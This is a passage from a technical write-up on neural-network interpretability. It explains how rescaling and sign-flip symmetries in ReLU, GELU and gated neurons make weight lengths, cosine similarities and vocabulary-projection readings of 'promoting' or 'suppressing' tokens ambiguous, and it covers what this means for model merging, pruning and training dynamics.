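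Before rescaling, however, the choice of score mattered little. Asiaee swapped activations between inputs and checked how often the pruned network still predicted the same class as the full one. With half the units of the small network removed, the two networks agreed in 67.5% of cases when the error-based score chose the units and 66.6% when variance did, and the difference was not significant. After the strongest rescaling, the gap grew to 13 percentage points. Ranking by variance is thus arbitrary in principle, but it did little harm at the scales that training produced in this network.

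Both networks classify images, and the units feed directly into the logits. In a middle layer of a language model, the same score would measure the disturbance to the residual stream, which later layers could amplify or cancel. The score also requires activations, so it can't be computed from the weights alone.

### Are there other freedoms?

Positive rescaling doesn't change cosine similarity, but cosine similarity would still be unreliable if other changes to the weights also left the function the same. Identifiability theory is about whether such changes exist. A ReLU network is identifiable if all weights that give the same function differ only by positive rescaling and by the order of the neurons within a layer. Reordering doesn't affect an interpretation, because neuron 892 would get a new number but keep its weights. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier,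 Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) cites algorithms that approximately reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs, but only up to reordering and rescaling.

For networks with a single hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, worked out every case. For almost all weights, reordering and rescaling are the only freedoms. Some of the exceptions are simple:

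- A neuron whose output weights are zero can have any input weights.
- A neuron whose input weights are zero outputs a constant, which one can move into the layer's output bias.
- If one neuron's input weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's, the two can trade output weights.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) deliberately creates the last situation by duplicating a neuron and halving the output weights of both copies. Each copy then has half the original neuron's congruence and contribution, but the same cosines.

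A less obvious exception comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan gives two networks with inputs x₁ and x₂ that compute the same function:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

At (0, 0) both networks give −6, and at (3, 0) both give −5. Each neuron's input weights in the second network point the opposite way from those in the first, so every cosine with them changes sign. This works only because the three input weight vectors sum to zero. A tiny change to any of them would break the equivalence, so a trained network is unlikely to have this freedom exactly.

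Deeper networks are harder to describe because their weights can sometimes change in other ways without affecting the function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) list several of these ways in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. For instance, slightly changing the weights of a neuron that is never active has no effect. They also generated 5,000 random networks for each of several combinations of depth and width, and counted how many showed no sign of this extra freedom. With four layers, the share rose from 25% at a width of 5 to 66% at a width of 15. With six layers, it rose only from 1% to 5%. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages can't be carried over to language models.

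Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that identifiable weights exist for every fully connected architecture whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two. In these architectures, the number of independent ways to vary the function is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, and some weights reach this maximum, so rescaling removes exactly one per hidden neuron. They also constructed networks whose weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous. In May 2026, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* reported that no general description of equivalent weights was known for networks with more than one hidden layer.

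*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth transformations of the weights that preserve the function whatever the weights are. Other changes that preserve the function therefore depend on special features of particular weights. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

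It doesn't cover transformers, where LayerNorm allows other changes to the weights. Once LayerNorm's gain and bias are folded into the next weights, the entries of x always add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry of w_in doesn't change its dot product with x. This is an example of another mechanism that Grigsby and colleagues describe, in which a neuron's inputs all lie in a smaller subspace. We can also add the same constant to every entry of w_out, because the next LayerNorm subtracts it.

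Unlike rescaling, these shifts change cosine similarities. For example, w_in = (1, −1, 0) and w_out = (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular, but adding 1 to every entry gives (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.45. Subtracting each vector's mean from its entries before computing the cosine removes this ambiguity. The ambiguity doesn't arise in models with RMSNorm, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean.

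### Which language models use ReLU

The original 2017 transformer, the first version of Google's T5 and Meta's OPT models (2022) all use plain ReLU. In these models, the length of a neuron's output weights can't be interpreted without the length of its input weights. GPT-2, the model with the " an" neuron, uses GELU. For GELU, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) lists only reordering the neurons as an exact symmetry of the feedforward layer.

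## Does using GELU instead of ReLU remove the ambiguity?

Unlike ReLU, GELU has no exact scale symmetry. Multiplying a GELU neuron's input weights and bias by any α other than 1 changes its function in a way that rescaling its output weights cannot exactly undo. For large pre-activations, however, dividing the output weights by α almost exactly restores the original function.

### The proof

GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), so for a rescaled neuron

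GELU(αz) = αΦ(αz)z

With ReLU, α moves outside the function and w_out can cancel it. Here a second α remains inside Φ. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that nothing can cancel this one. Suppose there were a constant c with GELU(αz) = c GELU(z) for every z, so that dividing w_out by c restored the neuron. Dividing both sides by αz gives

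Φ(αz) = (c/α) Φ(z)

Φ is always positive and rises from 0 to 1, so c/α must be positive. α can't be negative, because Φ(αz) would then fall as z grows while (c/α)Φ(z) rises. As z grows, Φ(αz) and Φ(z) both approach 1, so c equals α. That leaves Φ(αz) = Φ(z) for every z. Since Φ never takes the same value twice, α is 1.

The argument applies to any activation function that multiplies its input by a factor rising steadily from 0 to 1, including SiLU and the approximation of GELU in GPT-2's code. Godfrey and colleagues also rule out mixing neurons. With GELU, a linear change after the activation function can undo an invertible linear change to the layer's pre-activations only if the earlier change does nothing but reorder the neurons.

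Some rarer ways of changing the weights without changing the function don't depend on homogeneity, so they also work with GELU. Because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, GELU satisfies GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, just as ReLU does. The two three-neuron networks with opposite input weights therefore compute the same function with GELU, as they do with ReLU. In a model with LayerNorm, adding a constant to every entry of w_in or w_out also still leaves the function unchanged.

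### What the length of the input weights does

Let s be the pre-activation divided by the length of w_in. A GELU neuron then adds

|w_in| |w_out| s Φ(|w_in| s) d_out

to the residual stream, where d_out is the direction of w_out. For a ReLU neuron, a step from 0 to 1 at s = 0 takes the place of Φ, and the two lengths matter only through their product. With GELU, the length of w_in appears a second time, inside Φ, where it determines how sharply the neuron switches on. Φ(|w_in| s) rises from 0.025 to 0.975 over a range of s about 3.9/|w_in| wide. If w_in has length 5, the range is about 0.8 wide, and if it has length 50, about 0.08.

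Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, describes GELU as the average output of a gate whose threshold is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gate outputs z if z exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. ReLU is the case where the threshold is always 0. On the scale of s, the threshold's standard deviation is 1/|w_in|, so a longer input weight vector makes the threshold vary less.

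Rescaling a GELU neuron is thus like giving it a slightly different activation function. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) treats the common activation functions as one family, zσ(βz), where σ is the logistic function. β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 is close to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. Multiplying w_in and b by α and dividing w_out by α has the same effect as multiplying β by α.

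### How much a rescaling changes

Suppose someone rescales a GELU neuron in this way, as if it used ReLU. In units of the original w_out, its activation changes from zΦ(z) to zΦ(αz), a difference of

z(Φ(αz) − Φ(z))

The table gives the rescaled activation for four pre-activations. The column for α = 1 is the original neuron.

| Original pre-activation z | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 | ReLU |
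|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.543 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.240 | −0.154 | −0.079 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.346 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.457 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5 |

When α is above 1, the neuron moves towards ReLU but never past it, so the change is always smaller than the gap between GELU and ReLU, which is |z|(1 − Φ(|z|)). This gap is largest at pre-activations of about ±0.75, where it is 0.17, and shrinks very fast as |z| grows further. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses the fact that the gap is always below the height of the normal curve at z, which is 0.0044 at z = 3 and about 0.0000015 at z = 5. Neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers near 5 are at least 0.004 apart, so at that precision the change at z = 5 would disappear in rounding.

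When α is below 1, the neuron moves away from ReLU, towards the straight line z/2. With the input weights reduced to a tenth (α = 0.1), the neuron's contribution at z = 5 falls from 5 to 3.46 times the original w_out. At z = −5, the original neuron adds almost nothing, but the rescaled one adds −1.54 times the original w_out. The error grows with z while αz is close to zero, and shrinks once αz is far from zero. For α = 0.1, it peaks at about 1.7 near z = 7.5 and is down to 0.04 at z = 30. In general the error stays below 0.17/α, so no single limit holds for every α below 1.

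Enlarging a GELU neuron's w_in while shrinking its w_out to compensate can make its congruence with a token arbitrarily small. This changes the neuron's direct contribution to the token's logit, measured before the final normalisation, by at most 0.17 times the original congruence. Raising the congruence requires shrinking w_in, and the possible change in the contribution then grows in proportion to the increase in congruence.

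Godfrey and colleagues summarise the departure from homogeneity in one number for each factor. They assume that the pre-activation X follows a standard normal distribution and take the root-mean-square error

ξ(α) = √E[(GELU(αX) − α GELU(X))²]

where E is the average over X. They estimated it from 100,000 random draws. For large α, ξ grows in proportion to α, with a slope of about 0.127. Because the rescaled neuron's output weights are divided by α, the error in what it adds is ξ(α)/α. Evaluating the formula at four factors gives the values below. The last column compares the error with the root mean square of GELU(X), which is 0.652.

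| α | ξ(α) | ξ(α)/α | Share of typical activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.352 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.137 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.261 | 0.126 | 19% |

ξ alone would suggest that shrinking the input weights is nearly harmless and enlarging them is not. Dividing by α reverses this for large factors: a tenfold reduction does almost three times as much damage as a tenfold increase.

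Part of the error from increasing α is also easy to correct. For α above 1, the change is never negative, so its average acts like a constant, which one can subtract from the layer's output bias. For very large α, that average is 0.117, and subtracting it reduces the typical error from 0.127 to 0.049, about 8% of the typical activation.

### Where trained neurons operate

These averages depend on the assumption that pre-activations are standard normal, which Hendrycks and Gimpel also used to motivate GELU. Half of all pre-activations would then be negative. But in *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with GELU and found that 89.3% of its pre-activations were negative.

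Rossi measured how many pre-activations fall close to zero in small GPT models. The models used a simplified version of GELU that is exactly the same as ReLU for pre-activations below −1.25 or above 1.25. Between those values, it follows a curve that matches GELU's bend at zero.

| Training text | Below −1.25 | Between | Above 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 20.2% | 79.4% | 0.35% |
| WikiText-2 | 11.7% | 88.1% | 0.18% |
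| Shakespeare, by character | 4.4% | 95.4% | 0.18% |
| *Standard normal, for comparison* | 10.6% | 78.9% | 10.6% |

Most pre-activations in these models thus fall in the curved region, where scale affects the output. *Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion for High-Performance Spiking Transformer* (2025) reports that GELU's inputs also cluster near zero in two vision transformers. But the normal distribution fits Rossi's models poorly, since it would put at least 30 times as many values above 1.25 as the models produce.

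Even if most of a neuron's pre-activations fall in the range where its scale matters, its largest effects can come from outside that range, because the few large activations add far more to the residual stream. In the five layers for which Shvetsov and colleagues list the spread of activations in their GELU model, the largest activation ranged from about 10 to 43. An activation of 10 adds nearly 60 times as much as the most negative value GELU can produce. If the output weights are rescaled to compensate, doubling the input weights has almost no effect on that contribution, and dividing them by 3 changes it by less than 0.1%.

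### Rescaling every neuron at once

The small errors could still add up over thousands of neurons. Replacing GELU with ReLU throughout a trained model tests this, because rescaling a GELU neuron by a larger and larger α brings it closer to a ReLU neuron. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this replacement in the language model Falcon 7B, then trained it on a further 30 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on nine tasks was 65.2%, compared with 66.8% for the original. *MoEfication* (2021) had made the same change in BERT-Large, also with further training, and accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 93.5% to 93.1%.

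Falcon lost accuracy at the switch and quickly recovered most of it with further training. This suggests that the errors accumulate, but that a trained model can adapt to them. The distribution of Falcon's pre-activations hardly changed during the further training. About 94% of its activations were exactly zero afterwards, so a similar share of the original model's pre-activations were probably negative.

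At the other extreme, as α approaches 0, every neuron becomes linear and so does the layer. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP layer at a time with the linear map that best fitted its outputs. In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. Other models depended more on the curvature. In the smallest Pythia model, replacing one of the layers more than doubled perplexity.

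The results for GPT-2 Large don't mean that its input weights could be shrunk freely, because Balogh fitted each linear map to the layer's actual outputs, which does less damage than rescaling. An average over all tokens can also hide the loss of a rare prediction. GPT-2 Large ranks " an" first so rarely that a layer could lose its ability to promote " an" entirely with little effect on perplexity. Replacing layer 31, which contains the " an" neuron, increased perplexity the most, though a single neuron is unlikely to explain that.

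### Do transformers become homogeneous as they train?

An older line of research suggests that scale may matter less as training goes on. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 saved versions of Google's T5 from different points in its training. The overall length of its weights grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. They call a function f of the weights θ approximately k-homogeneous if, for large enough weights and any c of at least 1,

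|f(cθ) − c^k f(θ)| ≤ exp(−d|θ|)

for some fixed positive d. Multiplying all the weights by c then multiplies the output by c^k, apart from an error that vanishes exponentially as the weights grow. They prove that a transformer encoder without biases has this property with k = 1.

The proof assumes ReLU, for which the MLP layers cause no error. The same reasoning plausibly applies to GELU, since longer input weight vectors push pre-activations away from the curved region, but this would need a separate proof. The existing proof also concerns a different operation, in which all weights grow together and none shrink to compensate.

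Merrill and colleagues also tested trained models by multiplying all their weights by 1,000 and measuring the cosine similarity between their internal vectors before and after. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but only 0.65 for RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT and uses GELU. One layer earlier, RoBERTa reached 0.94. Most randomly initialised models scored close to 0. Multiplying the weights by 1,000 makes GELU very close to ReLU, but it also makes each attention head attend only to its highest-scoring positions. The test can't separate these two effects, so it only indirectly supports the idea that scale has little effect on GELU neurons. Rossi's counts, from much smaller models, suggest that training can leave most pre-activations in the curved region.

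### Back to the "an" neuron

The size of the output weights in GPT-2 is not strictly arbitrary, because GPT-2 uses GELU. This point, made in the discussion of Miller and Neo's write-up, answers the objection that it is. Congruence is the contribution to a logit per unit of activation, and the width of GELU's curve gives that unit a fixed meaning that it lacks with ReLU.

With GELU, the objection still holds approximately. Suppose someone divides neuron 892's input weights and bias by 3 and multiplies its output weights by 3. Its congruence with every token triples, which could move it far up a ranking of neurons. Yet where its activation was 10, about the level above which it reliably predicts " an", it now adds 9.996 times the original w_out instead of 10 times. The output changes more where the neuron is nearly off. At a pre-activation of −1, its contribution goes from −0.16 to −0.37 times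 the original w_out, which lowers the logit of " an" slightly more than before.

How far one can rescale a GELU neuron before the model's predictions change therefore depends on its pre-activations and on how much small errors near zero affect later layers, neither of which can be determined from the neuron's own weights.

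## What freedom of scale and sign do gated neurons have?

Most current language models use gated neurons, which have an exact scale symmetry that GELU neurons lack. The scale factor can be negative as well as positive, so one can rewrite a gated neuron with its output weights pointing the opposite way without changing the model's output on any text.

### The gated neuron

A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, w_gate and w_up. It adds the following vector to the residual stream:

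SiLU(w_gate·x) (w_up·x) w_out

A gated neuron's activation is its gate, SiLU(w_gate·x), multiplied by w_up·x. The gate is close to zero when w_gate·x is far below zero, and grows with w_gate·x above zero. Since w_up·x doesn't pass through an activation function, the neuron's activation can be a large negative number, whereas an ungated GELU neuron's activation never falls below −0.17. For example, if w_gate·x is 2 and w_up·x is −3, the activation is 1.76 × (−3) = −5.28, and the neuron subtracts 5.28 times w_out from the residual stream.

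This design is called SwiGLU when the gate uses SiLU and GeGLU when it uses GELU. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making such layers sparser, describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant and gives Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. OLMo also uses SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GeGLU. Llama-style models usually have no biases in these layers. Papers name the vectors differently, and some call w_up "w_in".

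### Trading scale between w_up and w_out

Multiply w_up by a number c and divide w_out by c:

SiLU(w_gate·x) (c w_up·x) (w_out/c) = SiLU(w_gate·x) (w_up·x) w_out

The two factors cancel for every x and every nonzero c. (If w_up has a bias, c must multiply that too.) In a ReLU neuron, the factor has to pass through the activation function, which works only if the factor is positive. In a gated neuron, it bypasses the activation function, so c can be negative, and the cancellation holds even though SiLU and GELU aren't homogeneous.

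*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves this for positive c. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) states it for any invertible diagonal matrix, which means each neuron can have its own nonzero factor of either sign. TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) has 22 layers with 5,632 gated neurons each, so one can choose about 124,000 factors independently.

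On a computer, scaling by most values of c causes small rounding errors, but scaling by −1 causes none because it changes only the sign of each stored number.

### Why the gate vector is different

No change to w_up or w_out can exactly undo a rescaling of w_gate, for the same reason that GELU neurons have no exact scale symmetry.

When z = w_gate·x is large and positive, scaling w_gate up and w_out down by the same factor leaves the neuron's contribution nearly unchanged, though the approximation is less accurate with SiLU than with GELU. At z = 5, doubling w_gate and halving w_out changes the contribution by about 0.7% with SiLU and by less than a millionth with GELU.

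Flipping the sign of w_gate isn't free either. SiLU splits into two parts:

SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2)

Replacing z with −z reverses the sign of z/2 but leaves the other part unchanged. Flipping w_up or w_out reverses both parts, so it can't undo the change. Shi and Fu (2026) find in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* that the function of such a layer determines the length, direction and sign of each w_gate, but determines w_up and w_out only up to a factor that multiplies one and divides the other.

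As with ReLU, some special weights allow more freedom. Suppose one neuron has w_gate = p, w_up = q and output weights w, while another has w_gate = q, w_up = p and output weights −w. Flipping the signs of both gate vectors then leaves the sum of the two neurons' contributions unchanged. A trained model is unlikely to contain two neurons that match this exactly.

The table compares the exact freedoms of single neurons, leaving aside such special cases and the reordering of neurons. It includes gated neurons with ReLU in the gate, where the homogeneity of ReLU allows a second exchange of scale.

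| Neuron | Exact exchange | Allowed factors | Can w_out reverse direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | w_in and b times α, w_out divided by α | α above 0 | No |
| GELU | None | – | No |
| Gated, with SiLU or GELU | w_up times c, w_out divided by c | Any c except 0 | Yes |
| Gated, with ReLU | The same, and also w_gate times α, w_out divided by α | Any c except 0, α above 0 | Yes |

### "Promotes" and "suppresses"

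Setting c = −1 flips the signs of both w_up and w_out. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this preserves the neuron's behaviour. However, the flip greatly affects vocabulary projection.

Suppose a neuron's w_out has a dot product of 3 with a token's unembedding vector u_t, so w_out points towards u_t. On some text, w_gate·x is 2, w_up·x is 1.5, and the final normalisation divides by 1.

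| | Original | Rewritten with c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| w_gate·x | 2 | 2 |
| w_up·x | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Activation | 2.64 | −2.64 |
| w_out·u_t | 3 | −3 |
| Contribution to the token's logit | 7.93 | 7.93 |

Sorting the vocabulary by w_out·u_t puts the token near the top of the list for the original neuron and near the bottom for the rewritten one. The ranking would suggest that one version promotes the token and the other suppresses it, although both raise its logit by 7.93. On a text where the original neuron's w_up·x is −1.5 and the gate is the same, both versions lower the logit by 7.93.

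Rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the order of its token list, but rewriting a gated neuron with a negative c reverses it. The value of c also changes the congruences, so a congruence of 3 can become 30, −0.3 or any other number except zero.

Ungated neurons don't have this problem because their large activations are always positive. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) relies on this to distinguish two kinds of neurons in GPT-2. Both kinds have extreme values of w_out·u_t for a few tokens, which gives the distribution a high kurtosis (heavy tails). The distribution has a positive skew in "prediction" neurons and a negative skew in "suppression" neurons. For a gated neuron, the sign flip reverses the skew but leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so the output weights can show that the neuron affects a few tokens strongly, but not whether it makes them more or less likely.

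The words "promotes" and "suppresses" are therefore undefined for a gated neuron from w_out alone. Defining them requires either a rule for choosing the sign or the usual sign of w_up·x when the gate is open.

One possible rule is to choose the version in which w_gate and w_up have a positive cosine similarity. Researchers who start from differently signed copies would then get the same token lists. But Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular in many neurons, and for these the choice would depend on the sign of a cosine similarity close to zero. The rule also doesn't guarantee that w_up·x is usually positive. In one OLMo neuron whose w_gate and w_up are very similar, w_up·x was usually negative when the gate was open.

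Finding the usual sign of w_up·x requires running the model, and a neuron may not have one. If w_up·x is positive in half of the contexts that open the gate and negative in the other half, the neuron promotes its tokens in some contexts and suppresses them in others, whichever sign convention is used.

### Which cosines keep their sign

A positive c leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. A negative c flips the sign of those that involve exactly one of w_up and w_out, without changing their magnitude.

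| Cosine similarity between | After flipping w_up and w_out |
|---|---|
| w_up and w_out | unchanged |
| w_gate and a token's vector | unchanged |
| w_gate and w_up | sign reverses |
| w_gate and w_out | sign reverses |
| w_up and a token's vector | sign reverses |
| w_out and a token's vector | sign reverses |

If w_up and w_out both change sign, their cosines with a token's vector both reverse, so neither cosine has a meaningful sign by itself. The product of the two cosines stays the same, so one can still ask whether w_up and w_out point to the same side of the token's vector. Accordingly, when Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons into six classes, they keep the sign of the cosine between w_up and w_out but use only the absolute value of the cosine between w_gate and w_out.

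Even the cosine between w_up and w_out doesn't determine whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a direction, because that also depends on the sign of the gate. Suppose w_up and w_out point in the same direction. When the gate is positive, the neuron adds to the input's component along that direction. When w_gate·x is slightly negative, the gate is negative too, and the neuron subtracts a little from that component.

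If w_gate·x is −1 on 95% of tokens and 3 on the rest, the gate's output averages −0.11 but reaches 2.86 when the gate is open. The neuron weakens the direction on average but strengthens it on the tokens where the neuron has its largest effects. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) warn in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that weight-based and run-time measurements can disagree in gated models for this reason. In the ungated models they trained, the activation function's average slope was positive for nearly every neuron, so the weights alone gave the sign of the average effect.

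### Four combinations of signs

A gated neuron has four modes of operation, because w_gate·x and w_up·x can each be positive or negative. The activations below are for values of ±2 and ±3.

| w_gate·x | w_up·x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | adds a large multiple of w_out |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts a large multiple of w_out |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | subtracts a small multiple of w_out |
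| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | adds a small multiple of w_out |

GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's 2026 tool, records all four sign combinations separately. For each OLMo-7B neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred in their collection of texts. They also stored averages and the 16 most extreme values of w_gate·x, the gate, w_up·x and the activation for each combination, along with where in the texts those values occurred. A website shows the results for a few selected neurons. Flipping the signs of w_up and w_out would swap the labels of the two open-gate combinations and those of the two closed-gate combinations, but each group would still contain the same texts.

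For a gated neuron, a list of the highest activations, like those in Neuroscope, mostly shows cases where both values are positive. It leaves out the large negative activations, where the neuron has the opposite effect.

Adding a list of the most negative activations still leaves out most cases where the gate is closed. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so activations in these cases are small unless w_up·x is very large in magnitude. They can still be informative. In the OLMo neuron mentioned above, the clearest pattern appeared when w_gate·x and w_up·x were both negative. Those activations reached at most 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so neither list would have included them.

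*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to examine negative values. It studies "Wasserstein neurons", a small group whose removal makes a language model collapse. The paper found that these neurons separate similar inputs by giving them very different negative pre-activations, especially in early layers. A search for the highest activations would not reveal this.

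### Consequences beyond interpretability

Exchanging scale or sign between w_up and w_out also matters when merging models by averaging their weights. If two models are identical except that one neuron's w_up and w_out have flipped signs in the second, they compute the same function, but averaging them sets both vectors to zero and removes the neuron. If the second model instead has c = 3, with w_up multiplied by 3 and w_out divided by 3, the average has 2 times the original w_up and two-thirds of the original w_out, which makes the neuron's contribution a third too large.

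Li and Shen therefore look for equivalent versions of two models that are easier to average. For language models with 160 million parameters, they found versions whose weights can be interpolated linearly with hardly any rise in loss. The rise was small for larger models. They combined the exchange with several other symmetries, including rotations of the residual stream, so the results don't show how much the exchange contributes. Some of the tests used Pythia models, which have no gated neurons.

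The benefit for compressing model weights is tiny. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for equivalent weights that take up less space in a compressed file by reordering neurons, rescaling w_up and w_out by powers of two, and using similar freedoms in the attention layers. This saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208.5 million for a model with 135 million parameters. The paper's largest reduction, 23.4% for a bigger model, came from changes that slightly alter the model's function.

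The effect on gradients is much larger. Some pruning methods treat a part of a model as important if the loss has a large gradient with respect to that part's weights. Rescaling weights also rescales their gradients, so suitable factors can put the neurons in any order by gradient size. Kim proves this for the case where none of these gradients is zero.

To test this, Kim rescaled the neurons in three layers of TinyLlama by deliberately extreme factors, between 0.125 and 10. None of the model's predictions on the test texts changed, but the 128 neurons with the largest gradients in each layer before and after the rescaling had a median overlap of only 35%. Attention heads allow a similar rescaling, and in a smaller model, factors between 0.5 and 2 left an average overlap of 79% among the top three heads.

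The rankings agreed completely after Kim rescaled both versions so that the paired weights had equal lengths. This rescaling fixes the size of c but not its sign. The sign doesn't affect the size of a gradient, but a researcher who wants to know which tokens a neuron promotes still has to choose a sign.

The exchange doesn't affect the loss, so minimising the loss doesn't determine c. The weights can still move in this direction during training. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) reports that they drift along such symmetries under Adam, a widely used optimiser.

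## What determines the sizes of the weights in a trained model?

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the ratio between the lengths of w_in and w_out without changing the model's function, but the ratio that training produces may not be arbitrary. The commenter on Miller and Neo's write-up suggested that weight decay makes the two lengths equal. This is provable for simple forms of training, but the proof doesn't cover the usual optimisers for language models.

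### The weight-decay argument

In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the sum of all squared weights (an L2 penalty). Rescaling a ReLU neuron by α leaves the loss on the data the same, but the neuron's share of the penalty becomes proportional to

α²|w_in|² + |w_out|²/α²

Setting the derivative of the sum of squares with respect to α to zero gives α² = |w_out|/|w_in|, which makes the two lengths equal. The sum is then 2|w_in||w_out|.

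Neuron A from the earlier example has lengths 5 and 6, so its sum of squares is 61. Rescaling it to equal lengths would reduce the sum to 60, while α = 0.1 would raise it to about 3,600 and α = 10 to about 2,500. The penalty is therefore much larger at extreme ratios than at moderate ones, but it barely changes between ratios close to 1.

*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this result the neural balance theorem and derives it for a penalty that leaves out the biases. If the penalty includes them, |w_in|² + b² replaces |w_in|². *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) traces the observation to Grandvalet's 1998 work. According to *PathProx* (2022), the lengths are equal at a global minimum of the penalised loss, however weak the penalty is. They must also be equal wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, since otherwise a slight rescaling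 would lower the penalty without changing the rest of the loss.

At such a point, the length of w_out is the square root of a product that rescaling can't change. Equal lengths would then follow from the training objective, not just from convention. For gated neurons, the argument implies that w_up and w_out have equal lengths but doesn't determine their signs.

### What gradient descent conserves

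Without a penalty, the outcome depends on where training starts. Consider gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, f its activation function, and v the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. Averaging over the training data (E), the chain rule gives

d/dt (|w_in|² + b² − |w_out|²) = −2 E[(v·w_out)(z f′(z) − f(z))]

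For ReLU, the slope f′(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so z f′(z) equals f(z) and the right-hand side is zero. The difference

D = |w_in|² + b² − |w_out|²

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the law from the rescaling symmetry itself. They compare it to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy.

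For GELU, z f′(z) − f(z) equals z² times the standard normal density at z. It peaks at about 0.29 near z = ±1.4 and falls to about 0.00004 at z = 5. D can therefore change, but mainly through examples where z is in GELU's curved region. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that layers with GELU or SiLU and no biases have no quantity that is conserved for every dataset.

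For SwiGLU neurons, gradient flow provably conserves |w_out|² − |w_up|². The activation is linear in w_up, so the same cancellation occurs as with ReLU. No conserved quantity involves the gate vector.

### The trace of initialisation

The initial value of D affects the final length of w_out. Write P for the product of the two lengths, which rescaling can't change, and ignore the bias. Then

|w_out|² = (√(D² + 4P²) − D)/2

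Neuron A has P = 30. If D were 0, its w_out would have length 5.48 and its congruence with the token would be 2.74. If D were 100, the length would be 2.88 and the congruence 1.44, although the neuron would compute the same function. D has less effect on the length if the weights grow a lot during training, because P increases while D stays fixed. With P = 3,000, the same two values of D give lengths of 54.8 and 54.3.

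A forum post titled *PSA* gives a smaller example, a neuron with one input weight of 2 and one output weight of 1. Under gradient flow, the difference of their squares stays at 3. The post calls such conserved quantities mostly boring, because models that differ only in these values behave the same way. They make the size of a weight harder to interpret, because part of it reflects where training started and doesn't affect behaviour.

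Initialisation usually affects all neurons in a layer similarly, because the squared length of a vector with 768 independent, normally distributed entries varies by only about 5% from neuron to neuron. Since D is nearly equal across the layer, a neuron with a larger product P also has a longer w_out, and ranking the neurons by either quantity gives nearly the same order. Initial weight sizes can differ more between parts of a model. Kim finds that in the Pythia models, the initial size of the attention layers' value matrices divided by that of their output matrices is about 0.316 times the number of layers, or 7.6 in a 24-layer model.

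### Finite steps, noise and decay

Kunin and colleagues also work out what happens to D under ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ. If g_in is the gradient for the input weights and bias, g_out the gradient for the output weights, and t the number of steps times η, then approximately

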